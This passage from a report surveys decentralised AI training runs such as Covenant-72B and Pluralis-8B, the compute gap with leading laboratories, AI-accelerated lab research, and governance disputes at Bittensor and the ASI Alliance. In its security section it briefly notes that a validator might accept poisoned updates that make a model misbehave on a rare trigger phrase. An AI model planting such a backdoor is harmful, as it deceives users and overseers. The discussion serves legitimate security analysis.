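| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

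Covenant-72B, which anyone with the right hardware could help to train, beat K2 on three tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It was close on most of the others, and its training took a little over half as much computation as LLaMA-2-70B's.

But the comparison models, LLaMA-2 from 2023 and K2 from 2024, were much weaker than the best open-weight models available by March 2026. Covenant also had newer training data than LLaMA-2, which could account for some of its success. Its MMLU score was 62.5%, lower than both comparison models' scores, until a short final training stage on higher-quality data that included many examples of instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison did not control for such differences. It supports the claim that a decentralised run can roughly match a central one of similar size, but it can't show exactly how much the compression reduced quality.

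After tuning, the chat version followed precise instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7% against 45.5% for K2 and 40.7% for LLaMA-2-70B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 63.9%, below K2's 79.0%. On MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, it scored lowest of the three.

### Pluralis-8B: seven stages on consumer GPUs

Pluralis Research built its system for consumer GPUs rather than for machines with eight B200s, which few people own. In its main run, it excluded almost all data-centre GPU models to test the hardest case. It had already trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, as Snewin describes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Failures were common in that earlier run, and some nodes could average their changes with only a tenth of the nodes they were supposed to reach.

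*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the improved system and Pluralis-8B, the model trained with it. Agora uses a pipeline, as SWARM did. It divides the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each worker, a node with a GPU, holds a copy of one stage. Programs called trainers, which hold no weights and need no GPU, carry the data from one stage to the next.

Faster workers get more text, and trainers avoid any that stop responding. Corrections have to travel back through the same workers that processed the text, because workers' copies of a stage are never quite identical. In a test with a model of 1 billion weights, sending corrections back through other workers noticeably slowed learning.

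For a text of 4,096 tokens, each stage produces 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 million bits in total. Sending this over a home connection of 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, and the run needed a very large number of these transfers. Agora makes the output 100 times smaller by restricting what the layers can produce.

For example, suppose a layer's output is always a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). A worker can then send (3, 4) as the single number 5, and the receiver multiplies it by the known pattern. Pluralis-8B has about 51 such patterns for its 5,120 numbers. If *X* is the part of the output that the receiver cannot already work out and *U* holds the patterns, the worker sends *XU* and the receiver calculates (*XU*)*U*ᵀ. This equals *X* exactly because the model never produces anything outside the patterns. That restriction gives the model less freedom in what it can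 learn, although there was no effect on its learning in the 1-billion-weight test.

**Averaging a little at a time.** Workers in the same stage train separately, so their copies drift apart. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, and cover all of them every 400 steps. The workers keep training while this happens in the background. When the average arrives, each worker applies only the difference between it and the value it originally sent:

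new θ = θ + (average − value sent)

If a worker sent a weight of 1.00 and has since moved it to 0.98, and the average is 0.96, the new weight is 0.98 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.94. Replacing the weight with 0.96 would discard the worker's training since it sent the 1.00.

A central service called the Authorizer decides which nodes can join. For this run, it required at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It also checks that each node runs unmodified software and assigns the node to a stage. It then issues a signed pass that the node must keep renewing, so Pluralis can remove a node by refusing a renewal.

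A computer that joins the training run usually has an out-of-date copy of the weights, so it spends 400 steps only receiving averages, then trains on real data for another 100 before its own changes count. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes around seven hours, so somebody who lends a computer overnight would contribute very little.

### Forty days of joining and leaving

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. 176 people or organisations contributed 330 nodes, but no more than about 60 could take part at once. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, including nodes that left and came back. Around step 40,000, many nodes left together and the model got slightly worse, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

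More people wanted to help than the run could use. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that asked to join, and 404 never got in. Those that did typically waited about six hours. Places were limited partly because each stage becomes harder to keep consistent as it gains workers.

The run processed about 170,000 text tokens per second. Relative to the total rated power of its GPUs, this was 63% of what a central cluster of H100s achieves with a Llama model of similar size. A faster connection made no difference once a node met the minimum speed. Nodes with longer network delays did less work, although they also tended to have less productive GPUs.

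The quality of Pluralis-8B is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues compared its training loss with that of a centralised run that had the same restrictions on its layers and the same kind of averaging. Pluralis-8B did slightly worse, but the comparison covered only the first 27,000 of its 60,000 steps. It measured the effect of unreliable nodes, but not any loss of quality from the compression itself at this size. The team was testing the system rather than trying to build a leading model.

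They also state that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis operated all 24 workers in the first and last stages, and four workers in each of the five middle stages. It also did all the averaging, because a contributor who disappeared halfway through could have spoiled the result for everyone. During the fastest part of the run, the first and last stages provided 30% of the computing power. If Pluralis used the same kind of GPU in the middle stages, its total share was about 56%.

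Contributors never had the whole model, either. This suits Pluralis's plan for contributors to own models jointly and earn money from them.

### What is feasible and what remains untested

These runs showed that a group can train a model with 72 billion weights over slow connections, and that consumer GPUs that join and leave during training can do much of the work for a smaller one. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's approach train a model eight times as large. Covenant-72B, which was already in training, was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1 and spent a bigger share of its time computing.

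Larger models might even be easier to train with Agora, because pipelines benefit from SWARM's square-cube law. But Avraham and colleagues expect additional stages to cancel some of this benefit, because the data would have to make more trips.

Adding participants is also a problem because DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of copies of the model grows. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 copies in training, Covenant-72B combined at most 20, and each middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 16. INTELLECT-2 reached 800 nodes only because they did not have to synchronise their weights. None of these runs shows how well DiLoCo would work with thousands of copies. For now, a bigger run would probably need larger contributors rather than many small ones.

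The runs are also weak tests of security. Avraham and colleagues deliberately made nodes fail during averaging and found that learning slowed badly when fewer than about 85% of nodes completed a round. But the failed nodes froze or disconnected, and none sent false numbers. Agora's main protection against false numbers is its check for unmodified software, and Snewin called the version in the earlier run "a weak form of verification". Gauntlet would catch changes that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but it might well accept changes that don't affect those predictions and make the model misbehave in response to a rare phrase.

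No run tested whether a network could finish a model without its organiser. INTELLECT-2 needed Prime Intellect's central nodes to update the weights, and Covenant-72B needed a validator to choose the contributions. If Pluralis had switched off its machines in June 2026, the remaining contributors would have held five middle stages of its model but not the first or last stage.

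## How far open networks trail the large laboratories

Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models. It compared runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B with systems such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that computation in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while computation in the leading runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in the early 2030s.

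### When the two trends would meet

At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5, or 4, every year. A gap of *G* closes after *t* years, when 4^*t* = *G*:

*t* = ln *G* / ln 4

At a factor of four a year, a 1,000-fold gap would take 5.0 years to cover, until December 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which fits a gap of about 2,000-fold (4^5.5 = 2,048), so the "1,000" is probably rounded.

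The date depends much more on the growth rates than on the size of the gap. Throughout the table, the leading runs grow fivefold each year.

| Gap at the start | Networks grow 20 times a year | 14 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.1 years | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 1,000 | 5.0 years | 6.7 years | 10.0 years |
| 2,000 | 5.5 years | 7.4 years | 11.0 years |

Growth of 14 times a year is a reasonable alternative to Epoch AI's figure of 20, because a 600,000-fold increase works out to 14 times a year over five full years and 20 over about four and a half.

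The 300-fold gap comes from comparing hardware instead of finished models. Epoch AI put the largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10^17 useful FLOP per second, and a leading data centre at about 3 × 10^20. The Templar figure looks too high. Nvidia rates a B200 GPU at about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for fast 8-bit arithmetic, so the roughly 135 GPUs in an average round of Covenant-72B could have reached at most 6 × 10^17.

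Open networks would also need more computation than the large laboratories to train equally good models. Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that training on 10,000 nodes takes six times as much computation for the same quality. If so, the networks would need another 1.3 years to make up the difference.

### Growth stalled in 2026

The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per text token gives the size of the two runs published in 2026:

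- Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

By the same rule, the first run of Consilience 40B used 2.9 × 10^23 operations in 2025. Growth of 20 times a year would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 in 2026, but Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience. Covenant-72B might not have been a record, since Epoch AI's range for earlier runs went up to 6 × 10^23. Pluralis-8B used less than half as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024.

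The growth trend did not hold, but one year is a short test, and neither team was trying only to build the largest model it could. Covenant was testing whether it could let anyone join, and Pluralis was testing whether consumer GPUs could handle the training. A single run could put the networks back on the trend, but it would have to be about 12 times the size of Covenant-72B.

Meanwhile, if the large laboratories' runs grew another fivefold in 2026, the gap widened from 1,000-fold to about 3,000-fold. Even if the networks immediately returned to growing 20-fold a year, they would now catch up in late 2032 instead of December 2030. OpenAI has not published the total FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, but chip counts allow a rough comparison. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, about 740 times as many as Covenant-72B had in an average round.

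### How much computing power a network could gather

To estimate a limit on the networks' growth, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware earlier projects had attracted. It uses a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second for Folding@home. A network running at that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-4 and 44 times as much as Covenant-72B used. Zimmerman and colleagues calculated a more cautious peak, which would give less than half that total.

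Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit, because it shows that a network with no central owner can attract enormous investment when it pays people well enough. Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's mining hardware and buildings at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre drawing a gigawatt of power. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025. The comparison is only of money, because Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a neural network.

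From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than before, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. At the networks' growth rate of 20 times a year, computation would increase 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. The estimate of three to six years instead matches growth of 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the networks were gaining on the leaders.

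To catch up in five years by growing 20-fold a year, the networks would have to grow 3.2 million-fold (20^5). Even if they reached the Bitcoin limit in 2.8 years, they would still be about 20 times behind and would then start to lose ground again. Cheaper and faster chips would raise the limit, but they would also help the large laboratories.

Data centres have grown far more than volunteer networks since 2020, when Folding@home overtook every supercomputer and there was some basis for thinking that home computers outmatched the laboratories. One leading site is now about 120 times as fast as Folding@home was at its peak, when over a million devices were taking part. Home computers have improved since 2020, so matching that site would take fewer than 120 million of them, but still tens of millions unless they have become more than ten times faster.

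The combined raw power of all the world's home computers, which might well exceed that of any one laboratory, is a poor measure of how useful they would be for training. Most have slow connections and too little memory for a large model, and their owners want to use them for other things.

**Spare data-centre chips** are more promising. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, while the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000. A network that could borrow 2% of the world's AI chips would match the largest site. Many chips probably sit idle for long periods, but Epoch AI doubts that a network could get hold of more than a fraction of them.

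Pluralis-8B shows some of the reasons open networks trail the large laboratories. New nodes had to wait seven hours to join, so chips that were free only for an afternoon were no use, and most applicants never got in. Owners of large blocks of idle chips can usually rent them out, so a network has to offer a better price or a good reason to donate. The companies with the most chips are also the ones the networks want to compete with.

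### Faster research inside the laboratories

All of these dates are based on the assumption that everyone gets the same benefit from a FLOP. That became harder to believe in 2026, because AI began to speed up research at the companies that own the best models.

The nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's AI development, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes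 other companies' models.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss (the base model's prediction error) of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Both changes have less dramatic explanations. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved its problems it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's own data fit this account quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. In the continuing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024)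 suggests that Anthropic got a late boost from reinforcement learning on reasoning. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later.

If these explanations are right, each company made a one-off jump, and the networks could make a similar one once they learn how. But if METR is right about the cause, the companies' advantage could keep growing, because better models would help produce even better ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

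A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose published research makes each FLOP three times as effective every year. If a laboratory's private research moves twice as fast, each of its FLOPs becomes 3², or nine, times as effective every year. The networks would then gain on it by a factor of (20 × 3)/(5 × 9), or 1.33, a year instead of 4, and closing a gap of 1,000 would take 24 years instead of five. If private research moved only 1.4 times as fast as published research, closing the gap would take about seven years. METR measured progress on tests, not the effectiveness of each FLOP, so these numbers are only illustrative.

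The networks can't simply copy the private methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI took some risk by publishing its loss figures, and Anthropic responded with its own in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, acknowledges that laboratories rarely share such data. When they do, a loss curve mainly shows outsiders how far behind they are, not how to improve.

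Even a leaked method might help a network less than it helps the company that invented it, because many improvements in training work better in larger runs like the company's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP 4 times as efficient.

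Outsiders can also use AI for research, by paying for a leading model or running an open-weight one. The large laboratories' advantage is their unreleased models and the chips they have for testing ideas. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly they release their models.

### Prime Intellect moves to one cluster

Under this pressure, Prime Intellect, one of the field's pioneers, moved away from distributed training. It pretrained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, used a network only to generate answers for INTELLECT-2, and trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster. Each step made training easier to manage and gave outside contributors less to do.

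By October 2026, Prime Intellect was selling training, computing power and access to models as managed services. In August it had launched Prime Agent, a program that lets AI models write and run code. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the program in that programming language in two weeks. The agents used about 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that Prime Intellect runs for its customers. Engineers set up automatic checks so that the agents could measure their own progress, which reduced the need for human review.

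This is a good example of a small company automating its own technical work without owning a leading model, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can automate AI research. The agents had an existing program to copy and check their work against, while a researcher looking for a better training method has no such reference.

The change also makes commercial sense, because customers pay for a model that works and most probably don't mind where the chips are. But a company that rents out a central cluster is closer to an ordinary cloud provider than to an open network, even if it publishes its code.

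### Marin: open research on donated chips

Marin makes almost everything about its training public, but it doesn't train its models over the internet. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. In August 2026, the project began training a model with 535 billion weights on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, paid for the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

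The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only 23 billion of its weights for each text token. The FLOP rule should count only those weights:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Huxiu's Chinese report on the launch, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives a similar total of 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is more than five times as much computation as Covenant-72B used, though probably still over 100 times less than Grok 4 used. Marin has only ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). For a group this small, getting computing power from a single donor was quicker than getting it from a network of strangers.

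Anyone can follow the run live, and the team publishes its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it goes. Before training, it published a prediction of how well the model would do, based on runs 300 times smaller. This makes a disappointing result harder to hide or explain away.

The failures can be as useful to other developers as the successes. In a small test described in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) raised the learning rate of one component by 20%. The largest spikes in the size of the corrections went from about 6 times the typical value to about 60 times. A large laboratory would normally keep such a finding to itself, and every other developer would have to pay to rediscover it.

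The team finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. The result was a base model, which still needed post-training before it could be compared fairly with the assistants and agents that large companies sell. The best available guide to how it might compare is Snowball, a post-trained Marin model with 67 billion weights. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Snowball 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

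Post-training may be harder than pretraining for open projects. Feuer writes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other small companies buy it from brokers or build private systems. Pretraining data is easier to find. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin's collection draws on 152 open datasets, though a handful of open-source laboratories produced most of the text.

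Marin distributes power in almost the opposite way to Covenant-72B, which let strangers supply computing power but fixed the data and settings in advance. Outsiders can watch and discuss nearly every decision at Marin, but one organisation employs the staff and one foundation pays for the chips. If the foundation stopped funding it, the team would keep its code and models but would need another way to train the next model.

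### Grants and borrowed models

Other funding for open AGI projects has been smaller. In June 2026 the nonprofit Sentient Foundation announced a $42 million programme of grants and investments for people building AGI in the open (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*). At about $35,000 per data-centre GPU, the whole sum would buy about 1,200 GPUs and leave no money to run them. Divided among many projects, it could pay for useful software, data and experiments, but not for a competitor to GPT-6 Astra.

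A project can save a great deal of computation by starting with a model that somebody else has already trained. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released. Anyone can also download DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each text token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, seven times as much as for Covenant-72B.

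Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, says that roughly 80% of American AI start-ups now build on Chinese open models. Brukhman, who founded the crypto investment firm CoinFund, thinks giving models away is a poor business for the companies that train them, and that decentralised training could solve this. He describes decentralised networks as training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

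The growth figures up to 2025 gave some support to the claim about speed, but the 2026 runs do not. No network has trained a model close to the size of the leading ones. Brukhman's worry about the supply of free models is more convincing. A project that starts from a Chinese model can stay fairly close to the leaders as long as companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek keep releasing new ones. If they stopped, the networks could keep using models they had already downloaded but would have to pretrain anything newer themselves. The most pretraining they have managed so far is about a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

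## Disputes over who controls the networks, 2024 to 2026

Two of the best-known networks each lost a leading member. Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, left the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance in October 2025. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing Covenant-72B. Both left in disputes over whether a few insiders controlled something that supposedly belonged to a community.

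### Three crypto tokens become one

In March 2024, SingularityNET, Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai, which runs a blockchain for software agents, announced that they would merge their crypto tokens. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN would swap them at fixed rates for Fetch.ai's FET, which the partners planned to rename ASI. They expected the merged tokens to be worth about $7.5 billion in total.

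Holders had very different rights to vote on merging the Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean crypto tokens, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Three-Body Problem* (2024). Fetch.ai's holders voted three times, once on the merged token and once on each partner. SingularityNET needed approval from a supermajority of its holders. Ocean joined without asking its holders.

The proposed governing council had four members: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai, Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET, and Ocean's co-founders Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon. Admitting a new project or issuing more tokens would need approval from two thirds of the council and a majority of token holders, and then all three foundations would have to ratify the decision. With two of the four seats, Ocean's founders could block anything that needed two thirds of the council, although no OCEAN holders had voted for the merger.

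Holders could not vote on the money each partner already had, and all three foundations kept their own staff, assets and treasuries. Mayer Brown also warned that neither the council nor the foundations had a fiduciary duty to holders, the kind of legal duty that requires a company's directors to act in its interests.

### Ocean leaves the Alliance

Ocean resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025. It said it had secured its own funding and would use part of its profits to buy back and destroy OCEAN, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Leaving was easy because conversion had turned out to be voluntary. Holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN, but 37,334 addresses still held the remaining 270 million, which people could still trade.

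The argument was over a much larger holding of 719 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, which Ocean had placed in a wallet with several keyholders in 2023 and labelled "for community incentives". The Alliance's joint plan of April 2024 gave it the same purpose. In June 2025 the group behind the wallet moved the assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands company with Bruce Pon as its only director. On 1 July, 661 million OCEAN from the community wallet was converted into about 286 million FET. The ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* cites Ocean's own account for all of these events. The wallet accounted for about 58% of all the OCEAN ever converted, so the 81% figure is poor evidence that ordinary holders embraced the merger.

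Fetch.ai alleges that Ocean then sold about 263 million FET, more than 10% of the amount in circulation, and so pushed down the price, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. The analytics firm Bubblemaps traced nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a private trading firm by 14 October, Unchained reported. A transfer to an exchange usually comes before a sale, but it doesn't prove that one took place or show the price. Ocean put the money raised at $22.4 million, less than a fifth of Bubblemaps' valuation.

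Ocean called the accusations false and libellous. It said that neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO, the community body that had held the assets, signed the merger agreement, so they owed the Alliance nothing. BeInCrypto reported that Ocean also accused Fetch.ai of failing to put 110.9 million FET into the contract that converts OCEAN. Converting the last 270 million OCEAN would take about 117 million FET, so a shortfall of 110.9 million could leave small holders unable to convert.

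The Alliance's best question was whether the community had ever voted to convert or sell its assets. If it had, Ocean could prove it by producing the record, since votes on a blockchain are public. If it hadn't, a court would still have to decide whether Ocean's descriptions of the wallet amounted to a binding promise.

On 4 November 2025, Fetch.ai and three holders filed a class action in a federal court in New York, with claims including fraud and breach of contract. They argue that Ocean had described OceanDAO as fully decentralised while a small group could move its assets. The latest step reported in Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025) was the defendants' argument in February 2026 that the court had no jurisdiction over founders in Romania and Germany or over a decentralised organisation. That argument does not settle who controlled the wallet.

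Goertzel said he was "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but left the legal side to the lawyers. He added that the Alliance would keep working towards decentralised AGI without Ocean.

### How Bittensor pays for work

Bittensor is a blockchain network made up of many markets called subnets. Each subnet pays for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts, storing data or training a model. The subnet's owner writes the rules, "miners" do the work, and validators score it. Holders of Bittensor's crypto token, TAO, can lock some of it behind a validator they trust and receive part of that validator's income. The total amount locked behind a validator, called its stake, determines how much its scores count.

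According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the network gave 41% of each subnet's newly created TAO to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. To decide each miner's share, the software finds the median score weighted by stake, with half the stake behind lower scores and half behind higher ones. It then lowers any score above the median to the median before combining the scores.

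Suppose three validators give a miner's work scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If their stakes are equal, the median is 0.8, so the 0.9 is lowered to 0.8 and the combined score is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. If the validator who gave 0.2 has 60% of the stake, the stake-weighted median is 0.2, and so is the final score. Validators also earn more when they agree with the weighted majority, which gives the other two a reason to score the work lower next time. The method stops a dishonest minority from inflating a friend's score, but it also lets anyone with more than half the stake cap any miner's score.

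The 64 largest validators used to decide how much each subnet received to share out, but since February 2025 the amount has depended on trading in the subnet's own crypto token. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens.

### Covenant's charges and Steeves's answers

Covenant AI ran three subnets on Bittensor, and its Covenant-72B drove a 90% rise in the price of TAO in March 2026, according to Unchained. On 9 April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept effective control of the network and changed it whenever he chose. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, Dare added that Covenant could not raise money or hire people on infrastructure that one person could undermine. TAO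 fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day. The table lists the charges, his answers as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), and how far the two accounts agree.

| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| He suspended payments to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so; he sold some of the subnets' crypto tokens, which affects payments as any sale does | He sold; a separate suspension remains an allegation |
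| He sold on a large scale to apply pressure | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | He sold; the two disagree about scale and motive |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power | He intervened for a time |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | He did not know what this meant | None |
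| He controls upgrades to the network | No answer | Three keys control upgrades; his personal control remains an allegation |

Both men could be partly right about the payments. Steeves may have had no special power over them, but under Bittensor's rules a holder as large as he was could still cut a subnet's income by selling. He said he sold because the subnets were not running and were configured to destroy almost all their rewards. That would be a reasonable motive for any investor, but Steeves was also a co-founder of the network.

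Bittensor's own documentation supports much of Dare's broader complaint. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control all upgrades, and "There is no on-chain voting today." Under the older design in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), the keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, needed the approval of a senate of leading validators, but Bittensor has since removed the senate from its software. A developer roadmap that was online in February 2026, two months before Covenant left, called Bittensor an "operationally centralized project" on its way to decentralisation.

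None of this shows that Steeves personally directs the other two keyholders. The evidence offered for that comes from the Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day of Dare's announcement with material from several whistleblowers. Unchained reports the site's claim that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure under Steeves's control, and that the other keyholders signed within minutes. Anyone can check the order of signatures on a public blockchain, but connecting those signatures to Steeves depends on the leaked documents. If the claim is true, the rule requiring several signatures provided very little independent review.

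### What changed after the split

Several other subnet owners publicly rejected Dare's account, and some defended Steeves by name, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. These owners know the network well, but their income depends on confidence in it. Dare said Covenant would continue its training research outside Bittensor. Covenant had already published the weights of Covenant-72B, so nobody lost access to the model.

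Steeves answered the departure with new rules for subnet owners. In May 2026 Bittensor introduced "conviction" locks, which let investors see how long an owner has committed to keep its crypto tokens, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*. A further step would let others take over a subnet more than a year old once their locked holdings passed a 10% threshold. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that the Triumvirate would have to act again to turn this on. (Const is Steeves's online name.) A release planned for October 2026 would also let owners choose how to divide their subnet's payments and keep up to 33% for themselves.

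Steeves promised a new voting system for that summer, but it was still not in use on 3 August 2026, when Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) was last updated. Under the plan, up to 20 selected people may propose changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members must approve each change. Then 16 large stakeholders and 16 subnet owners have between one and two days to object. If they do nothing, the change takes effect.

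Stopping a change takes 51% of these voters, or 17 people if each of the 32 seats belongs to a different person. This would put a check on the Triumvirate, which now faces none, but it requires busy people to notice a bad upgrade and organise within two days. Most TAO holders would have no vote of their own.

### How concentrated the holdings are

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, studied who held stake in Bittensor. They collected 6.66 million daily records from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets had about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

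The 90% figure includes miners, who often have little stake because their job is to do the work. Stake was still very concentrated among validators alone, with the top 1% holding about 66%. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own many of them and a validator's stake can come from thousands of holders who are free to move it elsewhere.

Lui and Sun also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all holders' shares. Ten equal holders would give 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and a single owner would give 1. The median subnet scored 0.089, about the same as 11 equal holders would. Bigger and older subnets were less concentrated, so some of the inequality may fade as a network grows.

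Stake also predicted income much better than performance did. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.5 and 0.8 in most subnets, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between reward and "trust", the study's measure of performance. However, trust measures how much validators agree about a miner, and they can agree on a bad judgement. The data also end the day before the February 2025 rule change, so they can't show how concentrated the present system is.

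The study proposes capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, so that it takes a larger group to form a majority. The cap worked when applied to past data, but the holders in that data had no cap to avoid. A rich holder could evade a cap by splitting a stake among many wallets, the same tactic that defeats square-root voting in SingularityNET's grants programme.

The lawsuit provides a much cruder measure for the ASI Alliance. The disputed community wallet held about 47% of all OCEAN just before the conversion in July 2025.

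### Where one party still decides

A vote among crypto-token holders is binding only on what the blockchain controls. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, compared ten AI projects that have their own tokens and found that only one, Cortex, runs its AI models on the blockchain. In the others, the people who operate the servers can change what a model does without a vote. The table lists who made the main decisions in three training runs and in SingularityNET's marketplace.

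| Decision | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B | SingularityNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code upgrades | Covenant for training; Bittensor's three keyholders for the blockchain | Prime Intellect | Pluralis | The foundation for shared software; providers for their services |
| Admission | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | Anyone able to generate answers | Pluralis's Authorizer | Anyone can list a service |
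| Scoring | A validator running Gauntlet | Marking software and validators | None; a check for unmodified software | Customers' ratings |
| Storage | Online storage for changes; public weights at the end | Central nodes and relay servers | Workers for each stage; Pluralis alone for the first and last | Each provider |
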